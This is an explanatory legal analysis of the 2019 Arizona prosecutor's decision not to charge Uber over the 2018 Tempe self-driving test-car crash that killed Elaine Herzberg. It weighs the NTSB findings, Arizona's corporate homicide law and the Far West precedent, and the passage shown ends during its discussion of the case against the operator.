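# The 2019 decision not to prosecute Uber over the Tempe self-driving death

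## The crash, the referral and the letter

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the cars, had put one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat as the operator. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed. The police file therefore named two possible defendants, Uber and Vasquez. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the question of Vasquez's liability to the prosecutors who had first received the case. Polk gave no reasons, and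 no court ever ruled on whether Uber had committed a crime.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes to improve safety, released its first findings on 24 May 2018. Fortune (2018) noted that the findings did not yet establish a "probable cause". The NTSB uses that term for its official explanation of a crash, which is separate from the "probable cause" a grand jury must find before it indicts someone. The agency does not assign legal fault, a point the operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later stressed in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*.

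According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of a set test route. It was travelling at 43 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with pulses of infrared light) first detected Herzberg, about six seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, put the figure at 5.6 seconds. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact.

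The car did not brake hard, because Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The company told investigators that this was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Volvo's own automatic braking was off in that mode too. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert her.

A car at 43 mph covers about 380 feet in six seconds and about 80 feet in 1.3 seconds. Uber counted any deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared as emergency braking. Braking at that rate over the last 80 feet would not have stopped the car, but if the brakes had taken full effect immediately, it would have slowed to roughly 15 mph instead of the 39 mph at which it hit Herzberg.

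A camera facing into the car recorded the operator glancing down toward the centre of the vehicle several times before the crash. She turned the wheel less than a second before impact and braked less than a second after it. She told investigators she had been monitoring the system's display, but police came to believe she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Herzberg was wearing dark clothes and crossing a stretch of road without direct lighting, about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, with a bicycle that had no side reflectors.

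The NTSB also found no faults or diagnostic messages in the self-driving system, and reported that all of it was operating normally. This did a lot to make the crash a question about the company, because if something was wrong with the car that night, it was the way Uber had built the system and chosen to run it.

### How the case reached another county

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose elected county attorney is the main prosecutor for most of the Phoenix area. The Tempe police sent their report to the county attorney's office, the public broadcaster AZPM reported in May 2018. The county attorney, Bill Montgomery, had his office check for conflicts of interest, and it found one. In 2016 the office had worked with Uber on a campaign called "Save Lives, Don't DUI", which encouraged people who had been drinking to call an Uber instead of driving home. The office had also promoted the service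 with discounts, according to 12 News' *Self-driving Uber death investigation goes to Yavapai County Attorney*.

Montgomery's office told the Tempe police chief that it believed the Arizona Supreme Court's ethical rules for lawyers required it to find another prosecutor. Such rules keep a lawyer off a case when another relationship might affect the lawyer's judgment. KTAR News' *Maricopa County prosecutors hand fatal Uber crash case to another office* quoted the correspondence, in which Maricopa asked Yavapai County to assume "our powers and duties in this matter". A spokeswoman told Dowd, in *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Hands Off Fatal Uber Case*, that the office asked Yavapai first because Yavapai had reviewed high-profile cases for it before.

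The tie was thin. It concerned ride-hailing and was two years old, and Maricopa said it knew of no connection between its office and the self-driving tests. Still, stepping aside was cautious, because a prosecutor who has promoted a company's discount coupons is badly placed to decide whether that company should face charges over a death, and whatever he decided would have looked suspect.

It also meant that Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, had authority over a death in Tempe only because Maricopa County had lent it to her, and only for as long as she kept the case. An Arizona county attorney's jurisdiction "ends at its borders", as the state's attorney general, Mayes (2025), wrote in *Letter to Pinal County Attorney Brad Miller*.

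### The letter of 4 March 2019

Polk had the case for about nine months before sending Montgomery a short letter (Polk, 2019). Its subject line names both the operator and "Uber Corporation" above the Tempe police case number, so her review covered both.

She began with the reason her office had the case, which was a "prior working relationship" between Montgomery's office and Uber. In her second sentence, she wrote that her office had agreed to review the matter "for a charging decision only", meaning a prosecutor's judgment of whether the evidence supports bringing a criminal case. The Yavapai office had not promised to take anyone to trial, and its role was to determine what happened on Mill Avenue only as far as that judgment required.

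Polk gave her decision in one sentence, writing that after "a very thorough review of all the evidence presented" she had determined that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation arising from this matter". The wording is narrower than it may look. "Evidence presented" suggests the file that others had put together, and she did not mention any inquiries of her own. She also wrote only about the company's liability, not that of the people who worked for it. Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, pointed out at the time that the government could still charge Uber's managers or employees.

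Polk then sent the case back to Montgomery's office (MCAO) for further review for criminal charges, because her determination "eliminates the basis for the MCAO conflict." With Uber no longer under consideration, the only name left on the letter's subject line was the operator's.

Polk also concluded that the video of the collision "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred". She did not explain why, but she was probably worried about darkness, since a dashboard camera can make a dim street look much darker than it would to a person in the car. After studying the car's videos, Tempe's police chief had already told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the crash would have been difficult to avoid, with or without a human driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Kratter and Morrison later quoted this remark in the operator's defence.

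So Polk recommended that the Tempe police obtain more evidence, specifically an expert analysis of the video. The expert was to establish as closely as possible what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night", and when, given the car's speed, the lighting and other relevant factors. The phrase "should have seen" concerns negligence, which in Arizona is criminal when a person fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. A case against the operator would therefore depend heavily on what an attentive person in her seat could have noticed. The letter closes by ending Yavapai's "official involvement".

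It is odd that Polk ruled out a case against Uber in the same letter in which she called an important piece of evidence unreliable and asked for a better version. The missing analysis was about the operator's view of the road, but it also bore on the company because, with emergency braking off, Uber relied on the operator to watch the road and prevent a collision like this one. If the expert had found that even an attentive person could not have seen Herzberg in time, the operator would have had a strong defence, and Uber's reliance on the operator would have looked much worse. Polk may have thought that Uber's legal position would be the same either way, but she did not write this down.

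Maricopa did as she suggested. Its spokeswoman thanked Yavapai for "an initial review" and promised that prosecutors would follow the recommendation on the video. A Tempe detective told 12 News that the police were conducting a lighting study. According to Kratter and Morrison, a detective later testified to a grand jury that the police had used an expert to recreate that night's lighting. The grand jury indicted the operator in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023.

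### What Polk left out

Polk did not name a crime. Her letter did not mention negligent homicide, the obvious candidate, which is the Arizona offence of causing a death through criminal negligence. It also did not cite A.R.S. § 13-305, the state's enterprise liability rule, which governs when a company itself commits a crime. She did not describe the evidence she had weighed or give reasons for her conclusion. The Associated Press called both prosecutors' offices on the afternoon the letter came out and got no immediate reply, according to the report in the Los Angeles Times. None of this was improper, because American prosecutors generally have no duty to explain why they decline a case, but it makes the decision very hard to learn from.

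"No basis" could mean several different things. Polk may have believed that nobody at Uber had been criminally negligent, which would be a judgment about this company and this crash. She may have believed that somebody had been, but that Arizona law did not let her treat that person's conduct as the company's own. That reading of the law would matter to every other developer in the state. Or she may have thought the case sound in principle but too weak to prove, in which case better evidence might have changed her mind. Better evidence did arrive in November 2019, eight months after the letter, when the NTSB finished its investigation and listed failings at Uber ATG among the factors that contributed to the crash. Without Polk's reasons, we cannot know whether any of it would have changed her mind.

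### Not an acquittal

An acquittal is a verdict of not guilty at the end of a trial, and it protects the defendant from a second trial for the same offence. Uber never stood trial, so it was not acquitted. No grand jury indicted it, no judge reviewed Polk's decision, and the letter did not bind any court or permanently bind prosecutors. A prosecutor with proper authority over the case could have read the same file, disagreed with Polk and charged the company. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber", and doubted that it revealed much about developers' liability in future cases.

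In practice the decision was harder to undo than that suggests, because the case had returned to Maricopa. Maricopa had given it up because Uber was a possible defendant, and could take it back only because Polk had determined that Uber no longer was one. If new evidence had then led Montgomery's office to suspect the company, the conflict would have returned, and the office would have had to find another outside prosecutor and start again. Yavapai had been free to consider charging Uber, but it had ended its involvement and had no authority in Tempe without a new referral.

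Despite this obstacle, Maricopa could have made a second referral at any time. But someone there would have had to decide to make it, and the office held the case on the premise that the question was closed. Kratter and Morrison recorded that when the NTSB's final report came out, a Maricopa spokeswoman said the office was considering all findings, including the NTSB's. In the end, the office charged only the operator.

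It is also doubtful that the conflict ended when Uber stopped being a suspect. Anyone defending the operator was bound to blame her employer, as her lawyers later did at length. To answer that argument, prosecutors would have to play down the failings of a company their office had once promoted. Polk treated the conflict as existing only while Uber was a possible defendant, which is a reasonable reading of the ethical problem but not the only one.

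### How later writers have misread it

News reports began to blur the decision within a day, though the academic literature contains worse mistakes. ABC15's headline, *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*, used the strong verb "clears". 12 News' headline, *Yavapai Co. recommends no charges in deadly Tempe crash*, was closer to the letter's legal effect, although Polk had described a determination about Uber and used "recommend" only for the video.

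One is that Polk declined for lack of evidence. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the Yavapai office announced no criminal charges for the crash "because of lack of evidence". Polk gave no such reason. Lack of evidence is one possible explanation for "no basis", but a reader who takes it as her stated reason will conclude that the law would have allowed a prosecution with better proof, which nobody outside her office knows. She also did not announce that there would be no charges for the crash, but returned the case so that Maricopa could consider them.

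The other mistake is to say that the courts decided who was to blame. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a set of Cambridge course notes, Chiodo (2026) writes that the courts found the driver "fully" at fault and describes Uber as "completely exonerated". No court considered whether Uber was guilty of anything. The operator was convicted on a guilty plea, which settled her own criminal guilt but did not divide the blame for Herzberg's death between her and her employer.

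The same notes repeat a claim that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case, the injured person or their family sues for money and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Polk's letter dealt only with criminal liability and would not have been a defence to a lawsuit. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, ten days after the crash by Kratter and Morrison's account, so no civil court ruled on the company's responsibility to them either.

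## The case for charging Uber

Polk cited no law for her conclusion that there was "no basis for criminal liability," so readers have to judge it against the statutes she would have applied. An Arizona jury had already convicted a company under those statutes over a worker's death.

### How a company commits homicide in Arizona

Under Arizona Revised Statutes (A.R.S.) § 13-1102, a prosecutor charging negligent homicide must prove that the defendant caused the death through criminal negligence. This means that the defendant failed to notice a risk, and that the failure was a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness, which can be enough to win a lawsuit, does not meet that standard. Manslaughter, the more serious charge, covers someone who causes a death recklessly, by knowing of the risk and consciously disregarding it.

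A company cannot itself notice or overlook a risk, so Arizona's enterprise liability rule, § 13-305, sets out whose conduct counts as the company's. Under the current text of the rule, *Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company commits an offence if the offence consists of failing to discharge "a specific duty imposed by law", or if its directors, or a high managerial agent acting within the scope of the job, engaged in the conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it. A high managerial agent is a company officer or someone with comparable authority over company policy.

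An ordinary employee's conduct can make an enterprise guilty only of misdemeanours, petty offences and crimes whose statutes make enterprises liable. Negligent homicide is a felony, and its definition mentions only a "person", so the operator's inattention could not by itself have made Uber guilty. Unless prosecutors could find a specific legal duty that Uber had broken, they had to implicate someone senior.

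### The sewage tank in Yuma

The most useful precedent concerns an underground sewage tank in Yuma, Arizona. On 24 October 2001 Connie Charles, a foreperson at Far West Water & Sewer, turned on pumps that sent sewage into the tank, although James Gamble, one of her crew, still had to climb in to remove a plug. Hydrogen sulphide gas overcame him and he died. Gary Lanser, a subcontractor's employee, died trying to rescue him, and another Far West employee, Nathan Garrett, survived with severe lung damage.

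The state charged Far West with two counts of manslaughter, among other offences. In 2005 the jury acquitted it of both manslaughter counts but convicted it of negligent homicide for Gamble's death, aggravated assault, two counts of endangerment and a knowing safety violation that caused an employee's death. The jurors could not agree on negligent homicide for Lanser's death, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Yuma Jury Finds Far West Water & Sewer Guilty on Five Charges* (2005). The judge put Far West on probation and imposed fines and penalties of $1,770,000. The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the convictions and sentences in *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010).

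The court rejected Far West's argument that it was not a "person" because only human beings could commit crimes such as manslaughter. Arizona's criminal code defines a person as a human being and, "as the context requires", a corporation. The judges saw no sign that the legislature had meant that phrase to exempt companies from particular offences. The code also explains how companies commit crimes and sets fines for them, which would make little sense if a company could never be the defendant.

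The court then considered two managers, Brent Weidman, the president, and Rex Noll, who supervised the sewage division and ran the company's safety programme. Both counted as high managerial agents because together they had made the company's policy on entering tanks, and both knew the gas could kill. About six months before the deaths, a consultant had told them what procedures and equipment federal safety rules required. Weidman later told investigators that he had "never taken the time" to create the programme. The court held that a jury could find the two men had done more than fail to perceive the risk, but it still upheld the conviction for negligent homicide. So a company cannot escape that charge by showing that its managers had noticed the danger. The court concluded that Far West's conduct had gone beyond even gross negligence and "crossed the line into criminal conduct", a passage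 the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2010) highlighted.

Far West also blamed Charles, who had turned on the pumps. Under Arizona law, another person's later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable and, with hindsight, abnormal or extraordinary. The court found her mistake "entirely foreseeable" because the company had given her little or no training on the tanks' hazards.

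In a separate trial, a jury convicted Weidman of negligent homicide for both deaths and of two counts of endangerment. The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his sentence of seven years' probation, a $50,000 fine and about $146,000 in restitution in *State v. Weidman* (2010). Charles pleaded guilty to endangerment. Arizona therefore prosecuted the on-site worker, the president and the company over the Yuma deaths, but only the worker over the Tempe death.

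The two cases differ in ways that would have affected any charge against Uber. Far West had ignored detailed federal rules on confined spaces, and it owed an established duty of safety to its victims, who were working on its site, whereas Herzberg was a stranger on a public road. When Uber ATG began testing in Arizona, the state's only condition for operating an automated vehicle was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. The closest thing to a specific duty was in the state's traffic law, which requires drivers to use due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, but it is unclear whether a company "drives" a car that its software is steering.

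A prosecutor would have done better to rely on the conduct of Uber's managers. That would also have reduced the need to find a separate duty, because several of the decisions at issue, such as switching off a safety system, were acts rather than omissions. In Weidman's appeal, the court relied partly on his "affirmative acts" in making company policy, though its ruling sets no precedent.

### Stamp's argument

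Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide. Her title echoes the words "recklessly tolerated" in § 13-305. She says that legislators and courts in Arizona and other states have consistently supported criminal penalties for companies guilty of negligent homicide, and that the evidence of flawed technology in the car and a "non-existent safety culture" at Uber fits the offence.

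Stamp thinks an academic article had to make the case for two reasons. First, she argues that the operator's plea in July 2023 ended the only criminal proceedings over the crash, and with them any chance for a court to consider Uber's part in the death. She offers her legal analysis as an alternative forum. Second, she sees a growing gap between the companies prosecutors could legally charge and those they do charge, which she links to new technologies and the large firms that build them.

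Her legal premise is sound in Arizona. *Far West* established that a company can commit negligent homicide there, and the state still convicts companies of serious crimes. In February 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals, in *State of Arizona v. L&L Investments LLC* (2026), upheld four convictions of a company in a scheme to defraud the state's Medicaid programme, with a $1,000,000 fine on each count. That case concerned deliberate fraud, so it doesn't show how careless a company must be to commit negligent homicide.

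Her premise about the evidence is worded too strongly. Uber ATG had a rule against using phones, a training programme of at least three weeks and cameras pointed at its operators. The NTSB called its safety culture "inadequate", which is different from having none. A jury would have had to decide whether the company's care fell grossly short of what was reasonable, and that is harder to show when a company took some care. One undecided case also cannot establish the growing gap, especially when the prosecutor gave no reasons.

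### What Uber ATG decided

Most of what is publicly known about Uber ATG's decisions comes from the NTSB's final report, which appeared eight months after Polk's letter. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three failings at Uber ATG as contributing factors: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who monitor a usually reliable machine to stop paying attention. It traced all three to the company's safety culture. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's conduct and weak state oversight as contributing factors. A prosecutor would have found the report's details more useful than its conclusions.

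Uber ATG originally put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made notes easier to enter. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

Uber gave up a safeguard, the second operator, in order to test faster, which bears on whether the risk was justifiable. The decision also comes closest to meeting the requirement of a high managerial agent, because it changed company policy on how Uber ATG crewed its cars, and somebody with authority over that policy must have made or approved the change. Whether a second person would have saved Herzberg is less certain, because that person's main job was to look at a laptop. But an operator with a colleague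 beside her would have found it much harder to keep looking down at a phone.

**Checks on operators.** With one person in the car, safety depended heavily on whether that person was watching the road. Uber ATG could have checked this from camera recordings, but supervisors said they rarely looked at them, and the company said it usually did so only after someone reported a possible infraction. It nevertheless caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its disciplinary policy required dismissal for using a phone at the wheel, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

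Those 18 cases may be the best evidence against the company. They show that Uber ATG knew some of its operators used phones when they should have been watching the road, and that it had learned this through a method that would miss most offenders. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If she had behaved like that on earlier shifts, even a brief random check would probably have caught her.

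This evidence supports two versions of the charge. In one, a senior manager was criminally negligent in leaving operators alone and largely unchecked, and the manager's conduct counts as Uber's, much as Weidman's and Noll's counted as Far West's. In the other, the offence is the operator's negligence, and senior managers "recklessly tolerated" it. The second version requires proof that those managers actually knew operators were using phones and disregarded the danger, which is a higher standard than criminal negligence. Uber's dismissal of nine people is some evidence that the company did not tolerate such conduct.

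Uber would have blamed its operator, Vasquez, as Far West blamed Charles. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine. If distraction is typical, it is hard to call it extraordinary, so it should not break the chain of causation. The comparison with Far West is imperfect, because Far West had hardly trained Charles, while Uber had trained Vasquez and told her not to use her phone.

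The software made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only if it recognised the person as a pedestrian and kept tracking them as one. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, and each time it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber ATG knew that people crossed this way. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A prosecutor could have used the training course to show that Uber had perceived the risk and left it to the operator. Uber later reported, based on a simulation, that with software from September 2018 the car would have recognised Herzberg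 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, which suggests that leaving the risk to the operator affected the outcome.

Uber ATG had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking and collision warning. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo had agreed to the shutdown and made it possible.

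The evidence against Uber is strongest on causation. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would also have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated upper limit for pedestrians was also 43 mph, about the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

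The technical reason for removing Volvo's system makes it harder to call that decision a gross deviation, at least taken alone. The decision looks worse because the problem could be fixed in months. By December 2018 Uber ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. The NTSB criticized Uber ATG for removing Volvo's system "without replacing their full capabilities".

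**The one-second delay.** When Uber's software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the alarm was false or she took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. On Mill Avenue, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

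Removing the delay would have achieved little by itself, because Uber ATG had also capped how hard its software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. On the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. If the software had started braking at once within those caps, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the full braking force that police measured on that road, the car needed about 68 feet to stop, so it would have stopped just short of her or struck her at low speed. A prosecutor would therefore have had to challenge the delay and the caps together.

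Uber limited automatic braking because of a real worry that a car braking hard for no reason would be hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end collisions of that kind. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking might be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected that a company which weakens one safeguard needs others to make up for it. Uber ATG had weakened its software's automatic braking, switched off Volvo's, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. The argument for a gross deviation is that the same organisation made all these decisions and each one increased its reliance on the operator's attention, even if a defence lawyer could justify several of them individually.

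### Who knew

Decisions by engineers and local supervisors would not have been enough to make Uber criminally liable under § 13-305, so prosecutors would also have needed evidence of what senior people knew. The best such evidence is an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. Gizmodo Australia reported that the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. The other recipients were five lawyers and executives, and prosecutors charged none of the seven.

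Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* reported that he also said some drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained, that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal, and that Uber should go back to two operators per car. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reported his complaint that the company had ignored near misses or failed to investigate them properly. Miller, whose job was to run the tests, had therefore told the head of the division days before the crash about the weaknesses in oversight that the NTSB would later describe.

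Meyhofer probably met the legal test for a high managerial agent. Noll met it as the supervisor of one division of a local sewage company, and Meyhofer ran a division with more than 1,000 employees. The NTSB found that Uber ATG had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and that its head of operations also carried out a safety manager's duties. The head of operations therefore held a position close to Noll's as well.

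The email has weaknesses as evidence. Five days is not long to act on a complaint, although Uber could have stopped testing in that time, as it did the day after the crash. Receiving an email also doesn't prove that someone read it. A jury would have wanted Miller to explain his numbers too. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quoted him. Uber's records showed only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and the test car had struck something in just two of them. Miller may have been including damage that happened while people were driving the cars.

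Polk could have known about all this. The technology news site The Information published the email in December 2018, almost three months before her letter, after checking its claims with current and former employees (Corbett 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Kratter and Morrison, arguing for the operator, say that a whistleblower at Uber had also told a Tempe detective that the company's safety practices and technology were faulty. It is not known whether either warning was in the file Polk reviewed. The NTSB's account of the spot checks and the Volvo simulation came too late for her to use, but a grand jury could have demanded the underlying records from Uber at any time while she had the case.

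## The case for declining to charge

Polk's office gave no explanation beyond the letter, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Any case for her decision therefore has to be reconstructed from Arizona law and outside commentary, and her real reasons may have been different.

### Morgan's "non-starter"

Phillip Morgan, a legal scholar at the University of York in England, wrote in 2019 that a criminal case against Uber was probably a "non-starter from the outset". His argument fills the legal half of a blog post he shared with McDermid and Porter, *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*

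Morgan wrote that carelessness that would win a civil claim is often not criminal, and that a large company is harder to convict of homicide than an individual. Both points hold almost anywhere. But the offences he named were British, and his example was Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which does not apply in Arizona. Prosecutions under that law are rare because they require fault by senior management. Arizona's enterprise liability rule creates a similar obstacle, though perhaps a lower one, since in *Far West* the supervisor of one division of a local utility was senior enough to satisfy the rule.

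Morgan also thought it unlikely that Uber's designers or testing staff had committed a crime. He gave no reasons, and he wrote before the NTSB published its final report. His view is useful as a lawyer's sense of how such cases usually go, but we can learn little from it about the evidence in this one.

### Negligence by the right person

Negligence spread across a division would not normally have been enough to convict Uber, because Arizona's enterprise liability rule requires fault in a senior person. Different people may well have decided on the braking delay, the single operator and the infrequent camera checks, and each could have given a reason for their decision. The rule does not provide for combining several people's ordinary carelessness into one gross departure from reasonable care.

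The NTSB's findings don't solve this problem. The agency concluded that Uber ATG "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", which falls well short of finding a "gross deviation". The finding is also about an organisation, so a prosecutor would still have had to name the manager who should have noticed the risk.

Better evidence on this point may have been available. Kratter and Morrison, the operator's lawyers, summarise a recorded 48-minute call between a Tempe detective and the Uber whistleblower, a technical programme manager. By their account, he said that two years before the crash he had emailed his superiors suggesting ways to deal with inattentive operators, and that Uber rejected them. He also said that operators had fallen asleep in the cars, and that Uber had moved to a single operator per car without an approved safety assessment. He claimed to have access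 to documents supporting this, and the lawyers say the detective never asked for them.

This is an advocate's summary of one man's claims, and it does not identify the superiors, who may have been too junior for their knowledge to count. But if the documents existed and had reached the head of the division, they would have been strong evidence of what senior people knew. The argument from mental state is therefore strong on the evidence the police seem to have collected, but other evidence they could have collected would weaken it.

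### The operator's inattention

Uber could also have argued that its own decisions did not cause the death, because the operator's inattention came between those decisions and the crash. The NTSB later named that inattention as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber should arguably have foreseen automation complacency, which the NTSB considered typical. But Uber could have answered that a company might reasonably expect a bored operator's attention to drift and still be surprised when one puts on a television show. The NTSB itself described the operator's longest look away from the road, earlier in the trip, as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

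That distinction helps Uber less than it might, because the company had already caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule. There was also evidence that operators would fail even without a phone. McDermid and Porter report that experts they consulted thought a person could concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most. They also describe a Volvo experiment in which drivers were told that an automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they must brake themselves. A third braked promptly, a third braked late because they waited to see what the car would do, and a third did not brake at all. McDermid and Porter don't give the number of drivers, and they call the experiment "just one data point". Still, if warned drivers perform that badly, it is hard to argue that Uber could not have foreseen an operator failing to brake.

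The NTSB's label does not determine criminal liability either. Marc Green, an expert on how people perceive and react to hazards, thinks the agency probably uses "probable cause" for whatever happened just before a crash and "contributing factor" for what happened earlier. In *Death By Uber 4*, he asks instead who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death, and concludes that Uber had far more of both than the operator. The NTSB's finding also came after Polk's letter, so she could not have relied on it.

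When Green applies his test to Herzberg, it helps a prosecutor less. He thinks her behaviour was probably the major cause, because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic. Arizona law required her to give way to the car, and the NTSB found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment. Uber's lawyers would certainly have raised this. But Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so it could hardly have argued that her crossing was unforeseeable. I think causation is the weakest ground for declining the case.

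### Arizona's rules for testing

Arizona had required very little of Uber. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor issued a new executive order on automated vehicles. Its only safety requirement for companies testing with a person in the car was to follow federal law, state law and the transport department's regulations. Companies testing empty cars had to send the department a written statement that, among other things, their cars could bring themselves to a reasonably safe stop if the system failed. The department had no process for checking whether these statements were accurate. Uber did not have to file one because it had operators in its cars.

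Arizona's transport department had advertised the state as an ideal place to test, partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required" (quoted by Kratter and Morrison). Federal guidance listed 12 areas of safety for developers to consider, but it was voluntary and gave them no way to judge whether their precautions were good enough. DeArman wrote in *The Wild, Wild West*, a 2019 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, that the state had yet to develop a legal framework for self-driving vehicles.

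Jurors in *Far West* had federal rules to go by, but jurors in a case against Uber would have had no rule on how many operators a test car needed or how often to check on them. That makes a gross departure from reasonable care harder to prove. It also seems unfair for a state to invite a company to test without requiring a safety plan and then prosecute it for having a poor one.

But the lack of a permit system does not remove the duty to be careful. Under *Far West*, a company's duties can come from common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as well as from statutes. Prosecutors also bring negligent homicide cases over conduct that no regulation specifically covers, and ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done.

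Jurors would also have had some benchmarks, including Uber ATG's own phone rule and its earlier use of two people per car. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber would have objected, correctly, that later improvements don't prove earlier negligence, but they do suggest that better precautions were practical. The lack of regulation might have persuaded a jury to acquit, but it does not explain a finding of "no basis".

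### Would a jury have convicted?

A responsible prosecutor who has enough evidence for an indictment still asks whether it is likely to persuade a trial jury beyond reasonable doubt. I find the risk of acquittal the most convincing reason for declining to charge Uber, because each of the other difficulties adds to it. Jurors could have accepted that Uber was careless and still have doubted that it was grossly careless, that a sufficiently senior person was at fault, or that the company rather than the operator caused the death, and any one of those doubts would have been enough to acquit.

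The operator would also have been a difficult witness. While she faced a possible charge, she could have refused to testify, and prosecutors might have had to offer her immunity or a plea deal to hear how Uber had trained and supervised her. If they had charged both her and the company, each would have blamed the other, and prosecutors would have had to convince jurors that both were criminally negligent.

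The operator's own case offers mixed evidence about how hard it would have been to convict Uber. Kratter and Morrison say the grand jury indicted her "only by the slimmest of margins", although by their account it heard almost nothing about Uber's failings. If so, even the simpler case was not easy. But the grand jurors seem to have been curious about the company. Kratter and Morrison (2022) report in *Demand For Dismissal* that the jurors' questions take up 25 of the transcript's 50 pages, and the earlier motion mentions questions about Uber's conduct. A trial jury might have been more willing to blame Uber than a cautious prosecutor would assume.

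Polk's wording was strange if her concern was proof. A prosecutor who thinks a case is arguable but too weak to charge would normally say that the evidence is insufficient. Polk could also have waited for the NTSB to finish its investigation.

### The police case against the operator

The police had much more definite evidence about the operator than about Uber, which may have made the company look like a secondary suspect. They obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that her account played the television show *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. In video from inside the car, they counted 166 looks down towards her right knee, totalling 6 minutes and 47 seconds of the last 22 minutes. A detective later testified that she sometimes smiled or laughed while looking there.

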